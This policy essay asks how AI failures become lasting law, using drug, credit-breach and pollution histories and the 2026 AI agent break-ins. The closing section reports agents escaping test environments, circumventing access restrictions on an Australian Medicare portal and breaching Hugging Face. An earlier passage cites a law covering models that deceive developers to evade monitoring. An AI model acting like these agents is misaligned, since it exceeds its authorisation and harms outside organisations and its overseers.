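# Regulation after a major AI failure: how one crisis can produce lasting oversight of self-improving systems

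## What incident-driven regulation and self-improving AI are

Incident-driven regulation means rules that are made mainly because a particular failure made them politically possible. Many of the lasting safety regimes in medicines, aviation, nuclear power and offshore oil began after a serious public failure, when legislators passed within months what they had ignored or voted down for years. The same may happen with artificial intelligence, and by then the AI systems involved may be doing much of the work of building their own replacements. That raises the questions of what the rules should be and whether they will last.

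It is hard to regulate quickly after a failure and also write rules that last. Legislators who act quickly write rules for the latest failure, but lasting rules have to fit systems that nobody has built yet.

### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operator authorised. For example, a pharmacy uses an AI system to turn doctors' notes into dosage labels, and the system prints 100 milligrams where the doctor wrote 10. The patient takes the tablets and ends up in hospital.

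A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In the pharmacy, the label is just as wrong, but the pharmacist notices at the counter and throws it away. The software fault is identical, so an investigator can learn almost as much from a near miss as from an injury. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

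The terms "incident" and "near miss" overlap. If an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a computer rather than only answering questions) gains access to a water plant's controls without permission but does nothing with them, the event is an incident because the access was unauthorised. It is also a near miss because harm could have followed. Organisations differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "near harm" events, while the widely used definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers only events that led to harm.

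Legislators have mostly chosen narrower terms, because a statute's definition determines who has to report what. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers "serious incidents" but not near misses. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (each law sets its own threshold). It uses the term "critical safety incident", and most of the incidents it covers involve harm. These are death or injury resulting from someone gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and death or injury resulting from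 a developer losing control of a model. An incident also counts without harm if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the New York act used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

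Under California's definition, an agent's break-in to another company's computers, like those in 2026, is a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt, the damage is catastrophic, or the agent also deceived its developer in the way just described.

Incidents are also harder to count for AI than for most products. A plane crash is one incident, but if the pharmacy software runs in 4,000 shops and gets one label wrong in each, that could count as one incident or 4,000. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the open problems. The answer affects more than the statistics, since people may never recognize thousands of small, separate errors as a disaster.

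### Announcements, laws and enforced laws

Suppose a pharmacists' association has spent three years asking for a rule that a second person must check every label an AI system writes, but the health ministry has always found it too expensive. Then a child dies of a mislabelled dose, newspapers cover the story for two weeks, and parliament adopts the rule before the summer. This is incident-driven regulation. The death made it politically harder to vote against the rule, although it revealed nothing about labels that the association had not already written down.

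A durable regime is a set of rules and an enforcing body that are still in force, funded and used about twenty years after adoption. For the pharmacies, this would mean that two decades later inspectors still visit, the ministry still pays them, and a shop that skips the second check still risks losing its licence. The definition requires all three conditions because a rule can stay on the books after its funding ends, and an agency can keep its budget but stop opening cases. Twenty years is a convention, but a sensible one, because by then most of the people who voted for the rule have left office and the regime can no longer depend on their memory of the child.

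A lot can happen between the failure and that point, and people debating in public often don't distinguish between an announcement, a law, and an enforced law.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a clear example of an announcement on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay stating that the company had moved the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a model) for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay was meant to strengthen security and alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and human values. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted the decision. A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day on which training starts. The post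 also concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. However, securities law protects investors from false statements and does not oblige Anthropic to keep waiting. Anthropic alone judges when the safety work is good enough to go on.

The same essay also called for legislation. Under Amodei's proposal, as Mathur describes it, companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test it, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release. If Congress passed such a law, Anthropic would no longer decide on its own when to start and stop waiting, as it does under its current promise.

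Companies can also learn to ignore a law that nobody enforces. For a reporting law like SB 53 to have an effect, officials have to receive the reports, notice which ones are missing, have the technical skill to question the rest, and be able to impose a penalty that companies would rather avoid. Enforcement is hard to judge from outside, because a year without fines may mean that every company complied or that nobody checked. A steady flow of reports that companies would have preferred to keep private would be better evidence that the law is being enforced.

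### The scale of self-improvement

A self-improving system is an AI system that does a substantial part of building its more capable successors. Developers mostly use the term for a series of separately trained models, where existing models do a growing share of the work on the next one, rather than for a program that rewrites itself as it runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides that work into engineering (writing code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next).

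Self-improvement is therefore a matter of degree. From least to most, the scale runs as follows:

1. AI writes code for researchers, who decide what the code is for, check it and run it.
2. AI runs experiments under direction. People choose the question and the measure of success, and the system does most of what lies between.
3. AI designs and trains a successor, and people approve: they decide whether the training starts, whether it continues, and whether anyone may use the result.
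4. AI designs and trains a successor with no human decision anywhere in the process.

Researchers now commonly use AI to write code. Anthropic says its own staff began in 2023 by copying short snippets from chatbots into their text editors. AI can also run experiments under human direction. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, researchers gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and tried again. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed nearly all of it, while two human researchers had closed less than a quarter in about a week. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale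 models. People had also written the scoring rubric and chosen the problem, and an AI designing its successor would have to choose the problem itself.

The case with no human decision is called recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic defines as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Writers also use the term loosely for everything on the scale, and many arguments about whether recursive self-improvement has "started" are about which meaning is intended.

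Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the database that American economists use to break jobs into tasks, offers a finer measure of where a company stands on the scale. It lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5. At 0 the AI adds nothing. At 3 it does large chunks of the task under close direction, at 4 it completes most of the task while a person supervises and approves, and at 5 it works end to end with little or no human involvement. Because each task is rated separately, one laboratory could be at 4 for debugging and at 1 for deciding what to study. Something like this unevenness appears in practice. When OpenAI sorted the output of its own coding agents by Epoch's list in *Research acceleration* (2026), high-level planning made up only a minimal part of it. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and warns that future systems may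 advance AI by routes that do not resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

The distinction between a successor that people approve and one that nobody approves needs particular scrutiny, because a developer can move from the first to the second without any technical advance. The same system can do the same work in both cases. The difference is whether a person can refuse and sometimes does. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if staff cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and the company already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its codebase. Under competitive pressure, a developer could gradually let real approval become a formality without ever deciding to.

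In late 2026, OpenAI says it is at the stage where AI runs experiments under direction, as what it calls an automated "research intern", while people set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. Anthropic describes a similar division of labour, though Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that AI might become able to produce its successor "in the near future".

### Generations and approval tests

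Each successor in such a series is a generation, and the generation time is the interval between one successor and the next. An approval test is the check that a successor must pass before its developer uses it or allows it to build the next one. Most product law has no equivalent to testing a product before it builds its successor. It is enough to check toasters before they go on sale, because toasters don't design later models. A faulty AI model can pass on its faults without ever being sold, if its developer has used it to build the next generation.

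According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic has committed to holding back each model that advances the frontier for 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The pause gives people time to examine the model, but it is an approval test only if some result would keep the model out of use after the 14 days.

Generation time matters to a legislature because the shorter it is, the more generations pass while a rule is being made. If the first inspection under a new law happens two years after the incident, and a new generation appears every year, the inspector examines the second successor of the model that failed. If a new generation appears every three months, she examines the eighth. Because each generation may speed up work on the next, the pace can also increase while the bill is in committee.

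### Why ordinary regulation fits badly

Ordinary product regulation relies on a fixed product and a moment of sale at which to examine it, and a self-improving system may offer neither. An aircraft type certificate remains valid next year because next year's aircraft is built to the same design. By contrast, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. Whether each counts as a full generation depends on how much the earlier models contributed to building the later ones. But an outside assessment of the company's research in the same period took eleven weeks, and an inspector working at that pace would regularly approve a model that had already been replaced. A rule that takes effect when a product reaches customers would also have missed the work that most concerns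 the regulator, because all three models were speeding up the company's research and were still unreleased when the assessment appeared in November.

Outsiders know little about this internal activity. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw internal data and interviewed researchers for the eleven-week study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details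 were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is a reasonable one for withholding details from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding them from a regulator bound to secrecy.

A company's assessment of a released AI model can differ from its assessment of its research as a whole. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two statements the company made about this threshold. In the technical report for its newest released model, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, it told the American securities regulator that the company had met the threshold,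 based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the research. An inspector with authority only over released models would have had only the first statement to rely on.

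## How a disaster becomes a law, and why many do not

The pharmacists' rule on dosage labels passed because a child died and someone had already proposed the rule three years earlier. Without that proposal, the death would more likely have led to an inquiry, an apology from the minister and a circular to pharmacies. Most failures probably end that way, and political scientists have spent about fifty years trying to work out which ones do not.

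### Problems, proposals and politics

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, carried out 247 interviews with health and transport specialists in and around the US government in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he describes three streams that run more or less independently. The problem stream consists of conditions people want the government to fix. In the proposal stream, specialists draft and revise remedies, often for years and without a specific disaster in mind. The political stream consists of elections, shifts in the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window opens when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, and it usually closes soon after.

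Kingdon's account predicts that if no worked-out proposal exists when a failure happens, the failure will produce hearings and little else. It also predicts that a law passed in a hurry will resemble the bill that was already drafted, even if that bill suits the failure badly. However, an open window is much easier to recognise afterwards, when an analyst can always explain whether a law passed by saying that the streams did or did not meet.

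Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. The timing matters because an industry that hears first can prepare its explanation before critics have the public's attention. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, adds that such events work differently in different periods and fields. By Birkland's definition, one wrong label that caused a death could be a focusing event, but thousands of wrong labels that came to light one at a time over a year could not.

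In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that policy stays the same for long periods because a small circle of officials, companies and committee members usually controls an issue, and a favourable public image protects the circle. When that image worsens, critics take the issue to other committees, to the courts or to state governments. Each new participant attracts more attention, and policy then changes a lot in a short time. Their best-known case is American nuclear power, where press coverage and congressional hearings had turned critical years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. On this view, someone trying to predict the effect of a failure should look at the years before it, because a disaster most affects an industry whose reputation is already poor. The theory doesn't predict when the change will come.

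### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a medicine it had never tested for safety. Reformers had been trying to replace the drug law of 1906 since 1933, when Senator Royal Copeland of New York sponsored a bill named after Rexford Tugwell, an official in the agriculture department. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but Congress had still not acted.

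That June a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections, as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and sent out 633 shipments. Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. (Counts vary slightly: *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*, a medical history article, gives 105, and USP, which sets American standards for medicines, gives 107.)

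On 11 October 1937, doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, which identified the poison and warned the public through newspapers and radio. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard on 14 October from a doctor in New York. The public and officials therefore learned of the poisonings within days of each other, as Birkland's definition requires. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to search for the drug, and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons Massengill had made.

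The legal basis for those seizures did much to build political support for a new law, because it exposed a gap that anyone could understand without knowing chemistry. Selling a poisonous medicine was not an offence, so the FDA charged the company with misbranding, because an "elixir" should contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no power to ensure its recovery.

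Political pressure followed quickly. Mothers of young victims wrote to President Roosevelt, and women's organisations campaigned for the strongest possible bill, according to ACSH, an American science and health advocacy group. Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, 257 days after the first reports from Tulsa.

The disaster also led Congress to add a major section to the bill, requiring manufacturers to submit an application showing that a new drug was safe before selling it. The 1906 law had mostly allowed officials to confiscate bad products already in the shops. Other parts of the Act came from the original bill and had nothing to do with the elixir. The Act also brought cosmetics and medical devices under control, according to the FDA's history. Kingdon's account fits this case well because the deaths got a four-year-old bill through Congress.

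257 days is fast for legislation, and Congress could wait that long because diethylene glycol would not change in the meantime. A self-improving system that produces a successor every three months would produce two in that time.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries prescribed for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, but in only an estimated 17 in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to let the drug onto the American market because the manufacturer had not shown that it was safe. The section that Congress had added after the elixir disaster gave her the power to refuse.

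The United States rewrote its drug law after a disaster that had happened mostly in other countries, and that its existing law had helped to keep out. It did so in large part because a bill was already before Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been holding hearings on the drug industry for more than two years, at first about prices and marketing. He introduced the bill in 1961, and in June 1962 his colleagues on the Senate Judiciary Committee cut it down severely.

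On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story about Kelsey and thalidomide, the drug she had kept off the American market. By most accounts Kefauver's staff had passed the story to the reporter. The Senate then restored much of the bill, Representative Oren Harris took a version through the House, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October, 87 days after the story appeared. The German manufacturer had withdrawn thalidomide in November 1961, so the main facts had been available for almost eight months before Congress responded. The medical evidence changed little in that time, but the *Post* story gave readers an American heroine and a way to imagine the same thing happening to their own families.

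Hamburg, in *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*, written when she was FDA commissioner, calls the amendments Congress's response to the malformed children born in Europe and elsewhere. That explains the timing, but several of the provisions have little to do with thalidomide:

| What the 1962 amendments required | How it related to thalidomide |
|---|---|
| Proof that a drug is effective as well as safe | It did not answer the harm. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and the trouble was what else it did. |
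| Controls on clinical trials, including a plan submitted in advance and, with exceptions, patients' consent | Closely related. The American company had given samples to more than a thousand doctors as "investigational" supplies, and many patients did not know that the drug was experimental. |
| Explicit FDA approval before sale | Related. Under the 1938 Act an application took effect by default after a deadline, so Kelsey had to keep finding it incomplete. |
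| Better quality control in manufacturing | Unrelated. The tablets contained what the label said. |

The requirement to prove effectiveness, perhaps the most influential part of the law, came out of Kefauver's complaint that companies charged high prices for drugs that did little. His proposal to limit drug patents, which addressed prices more directly, did not become law. A crisis can therefore help pass a provision unrelated to it, but not everything in the bill. The same could happen after an AI failure, when legislators would probably turn first to bills already drafted on copyright, children's safety or jobs. That is not necessarily bad, since many doctors would say the effectiveness requirement was worth having regardless of how it passed.

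### How attention grows, fades and gets steered

Waiting bills only pass while people care, and public interest follows a fairly regular course. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argues that American attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even when the problem is serious and unsolved. He divides the course into five stages:

1. The problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only specialists take an interest.
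2. The public discovers it with alarm, and is enthusiastic about solving it quickly.
3. People realise what a real solution would cost, and who would have to pay.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem enters a long twilight in which attention returns only now and then.

If Downs's cycle is right, a costly law has to pass before the third stage is far along. Kefauver's amendments took 87 days, which left opponents little time to draw attention back to costs. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea on US federal organisations and found that organisational activity peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. This timing matters for lasting oversight because Downs also observed that agencies and programmes founded in the enthusiastic stage tend to outlive it, though they may not keep doing their job.

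In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain how alarm spreads from a few people to a whole country, a process Downs says little about. In their account, people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. Two social processes magnify this effect. People with little information adopt what others seem to believe, and people who privately doubt the story keep quiet to protect their reputations. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall, and so more believable. They call this an availability cascade, and they call the activists, officials or companies who try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

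Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a site where the Hooker Chemical Company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 Lois Gibbs, a resident, began organising her neighbours after reading frightening stories in the local paper. She was very good at keeping the neighbourhood in the news, and once took a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol. People who questioned alarming health data risked being accused of helping a cover-up. In 1980 the governor's expert panel endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this had no appreciable effect on events. Polls showed that 80 percent of Americans favoured prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites, and that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean them up. Kuran and Sunstein report that here too a proposal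 came first, as the Environmental Protection Agency had been working on an ambitious bill before the publicity of 1978.

Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved the site ever posed a significant risk to anyone, citing a 1982 EPA study of 6,000 samples. But in 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that the data were insufficient to determine whether the area was safe. The case is therefore stronger evidence that publicity can drive legislation than that the danger was imaginary. If Kuran and Sunstein are right, the size of a legal response depends on how vivid and easy to repeat the story is, and can have little to do with the harm.

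They want to protect civil servants from this sort of pressure, with more peer review and cost-benefit analysis. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, criticise Sunstein's wider programme. They argue that people who disagree about risks are often disagreeing about how society should live, and that cost-benefit analysis hides this conflict without resolving it. The objection has force for AI, because the argument over how fast to build self-improving systems is partly about who should hold power, which a count of expected deaths would leave out.

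Meanwhile, politicians fight over what the crisis means. In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell compare 15 such contests. One side may deny that anything unusual happened or treat the event as a bad accident in a sound system, while the other presents it as proof that the system is at fault. Office-holders usually prefer to blame an outside cause, such as a criminal, a foreign state or the weather, because that leaves existing policy alone. Boin and his colleagues predict that the law will change when critics convince people that the rules caused the failure.

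A brief contest of this kind followed the elixir deaths. Massengill's owner said that "there was no error in the manufacture of the product" and accepted no responsibility. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, complained that he had to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding" and asked Congress for a new law. The owner's defence helped Campbell's case, since the company had killed more than a hundred people without making a manufacturing error or breaking a safety rule. An AI company that responds to a fatal failure by saying it followed every applicable standard would also risk strengthening the case for a new law.

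### Equifax: a large failure without a comparable law

On 7 September 2017 Equifax, one of the three large American credit-reporting companies, disclosed that intruders had stolen personal data on 143 million people. It later raised the figure to about 147 million. The data included names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, which Americans use to open bank accounts and can rarely change. The intruders had entered through a flaw in web software for which a fix had been available since March. The breach affected more than a million times as many people as the elixir disaster.

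Congress reacted at once. Equifax's former chief executive testified at four hearings in one week in October 2017. But that same month the Senate voted 51 to 50 to cancel a new rule that would have made it easier for customers to sue financial companies as a group. In January 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner introduced a bill to fine credit bureaus at least $100 for every person whose data they lost, but it never came to a vote. On 24 May 2018, 259 days after the breach was disclosed, President Trump signed a law that responded to it by requiring credit bureaus to let people freeze their credit files for free. The interval was almost exactly the same as in 1937–38. But the law mainly loosened banking rules, and the freeze provision helps consumers protect themselves after a theft without making the bureaus protect the data better.

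Several differences from 1937 could explain this. The harm was hard to see, because a person whose identity was stolen in 2019 could seldom show which breach the thief had used. Equifax also knew of the intrusion 40 days before the public did, which gave it time to hire lawyers and prepare a response. Congress had been considering data-breach bills for more than ten years, but their supporters still disagreed on whether a federal law should replace state laws, whereas the drafters in 1937 had already settled most of their disputes.

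Existing law also gave officials more ways to respond. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal agencies and the states, and by then New York had extended its cybersecurity rules to credit bureaus. This made it hard to argue that officials were powerless, as Campbell had argued with good reason in 1937. At the time of the breach, the party that controlled Congress and the presidency also wanted fewer rules for finance.

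One comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most. The visibility of the harm and the state of the proposals seem most important, because they would have been obstacles whichever party held the majority. If so, an AI agent that copies another company's files would probably lead to settlements and hearings, as the Equifax breach did, while an AI system that gives patients lethal instructions would be much more likely to lead to a statute. An unauthorised copy of a model's weights might be more dangerous than either, but the copying itself would cause no visible harm.

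### Counting the disasters that changed nothing

Comparing many events is more informative than comparing two famous ones. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) compares natural disasters with industrial accidents. In his wider work from the same period, Birkland covered four fields (earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents) and used congressional testimony to see what people discussed after each event. Most focusing events changed the dominant issues in their field. They could also mobilize interest groups, which often tried either to widen the issue or to contain it.

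The fields differed because of who worked in them. An organised community of scientists and engineers came to hearings on earthquakes with plans for safer buildings. No such community existed for hurricanes for much of the period, so the discussion after a storm was mostly about relief payments. In oil, environmental groups and the industry were deadlocked. Congress had argued about liability for spills for some fourteen years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

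Birkland found that most focusing events change what legislators discuss, but this does not mean that most of them change the law. The Equifax breach shows that an event can change the discussion much more than it changes the law.

Histories of regulation tend to leave out the disasters that led to no law. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 Act, opens by noting that scholars now commonly say new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. That may be true, but it is almost no help in predicting whether the next crisis will produce a law, because historians usually start with a law and look back for its cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has 200 serious failures in fifty years and Congress passes ten laws, each soon after a different failure. A historian studying those laws would find a disaster behind every one,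 even though only 5 percent of the failures led to a law. The 5 percent figure is the one to use when estimating whether a new failure will lead to a law.

A loose definition of "crisis" makes the problem worse. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* lists the Bhopal gas leak, but also slow epidemics and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*. If a novel counts, a patient historian can find a trigger for nearly any statute. There is also survivorship bias, because writers on lasting safety regimes study the laws that lasted, and a crisis law that a later legislature quietly repealed may not appear on any list.

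In his 1937 statement, Campbell reminded the public that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had caused deaths and blindness for years and was still doing so. Cinchophen was killing people through liver damage, and some preparations of thyroid and radium were poisoning them. All of these were legal, and none of them got the same bill passed, though it was before Congress for much of that time. Their victims fell ill in scattered places over long periods, whereas the elixir killed its victims within about two months, through a product with one name and one maker. Because the country, the law and the pending bill were the same, this comparison supports Birkland's emphasis on suddenness better than further cases in which a disaster did produce a law.

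Researchers can avoid the bias if they choose failures by size and date before looking at what followed. For AI, they could use the public incident collections, provided these include enough forgotten failures.

### Signs that a window is open

None of these signs is reliable alone, and some are easy to fake.

- A finished bill with a committed sponsor existed before the failure, and its supporters have settled their main disputes. The bill may still have been written for another problem, as Kefauver's was, and pass without preventing a repeat.
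- Officials can state the gap in the law in one sentence. Companies can do this too, and may offer a small gap that is cheap to close so that nobody looks for a larger one.
- Committees are amending text and scheduling votes. Hearings mean much less, because they cost legislators nothing and give them television time.
- Former opponents start to negotiate over the wording. Some of them may want a weak national law that overrides stronger state laws. The credit-freeze provision of 2018 replaced the states' own rules on freezes.
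- Victims or their families have organised and can bring the story back into the news after the first few weeks. Their persistence is a good guide to political pressure and a poor one to the size of the danger.
- An election is close enough for legislators to want the credit. Kennedy signed the 1962 amendments less than four weeks before the midterm elections. A close election can also lead legislators to pass whatever they can finish in time and leave the hard parts to an agency that has no money to carry them out.

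## What governments did after the AI agent break-ins of 2026

The first large AI case to check for these signs came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. By early December, Australia had promised a new regulator, the European Union was reportedly preparing formal cases against both companies, and two bills were pending in the US Congress. Neither Australia, the EU nor the US had passed a new law in response.

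### The break-ins

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws when the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. They reached test solutions in a production database, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), which identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public the next day.

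On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A testing partner had set up the tests wrongly, giving models that should have been working in a simulation access to the real internet, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* on the French technology site KultureGeek. The models used fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

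The Australian breach was the earliest of the break-ins and the last to become public. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines met access restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and looked for other ways in. It retrieved source code, login credentials and aggregate health statistics, and wrote files to the system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in an internal review in August and told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI sent the notice to a low-level public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, although the deputy prime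 minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week earlier.

### Where each response stood in early December

| Measure | Announced | Introduced | Enacted | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: safety duties for frontier developers, with a new regulator | 10 November 2026 | No, planned for 2027 | No | No |
| EU: AI Act | 2021 | 2021 | 2024 | Information requests since October 2026; formal proceedings reported as planned |
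| US: AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | No, in committee | No |
| US: FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | June 2026, as part of an earlier draft | Yes | No | No |
| US: White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Not a bill | No | Voluntary |

Only the European Union has anything to enforce, because it passed its law before the break-ins. President Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that dismissed its auditor would break a promise to the president, but the accord cannot advance any further in the table because it gives no official the power to penalise the company.

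### Australia

The Australian government had changed its mind about AI rules before it heard of the breach. In December 2025 it shelved ten mandatory guardrails that a former industry minister had planned (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised legislated national standards after all. According to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, the plan's top items were energy rules for data centres and payment for creative workers, and a bill was expected in early 2027. Parliament appointed a joint committee on AI on 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email arrived (Baker McKenzie, 2026, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*).

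Albanese's government then commissioned a rapid review from its own agencies. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations, accepted them all and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. Frontier developers would have to keep security controls at every stage of development, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the announcement included no draft bill, start date or thresholds for deciding which companies the duties would bind.

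One recommendation is that agencies consider a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would presumably not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the break-in, a requirement that makes ordinary hacking law hard to use against an agent's developer. The offence is still only under study. Nobody has tested the existing law either. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

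After the OpenAI breach, the Australian government added a safety regulator, compulsory incident reports and possibly a new crime to a planned package known mainly for data centres and copyright. The 1938 drug bill similarly gained a new section after the elixir deaths. The breach did not bring the Australian bill forward. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* gives its date as 2027, which was already the plan in July.

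By 2 December the joint committee had issued its final report, with 46 recommendations. It proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" and giving Australia's AI Safety Institute more money. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) points out that none of the recommendations changes current law. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test frontier models. A regulator without such people would have to rely on the companies' own explanations.

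### The European Union

OpenAI and Anthropic each briefed the European Commission, the EU's executive, on the break-ins before going public, officials said on 31 July in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October, after the commissioner for digital technology, Henna Virkkunen, had called a meeting of the AI Office's scientific experts, the Commission sent each company two formal requests for information. It received the replies on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests.

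The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing. The Act contains exemptions for research, and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during a test unless the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the Commission believes happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. That argument would apply even if the agents had never got out.

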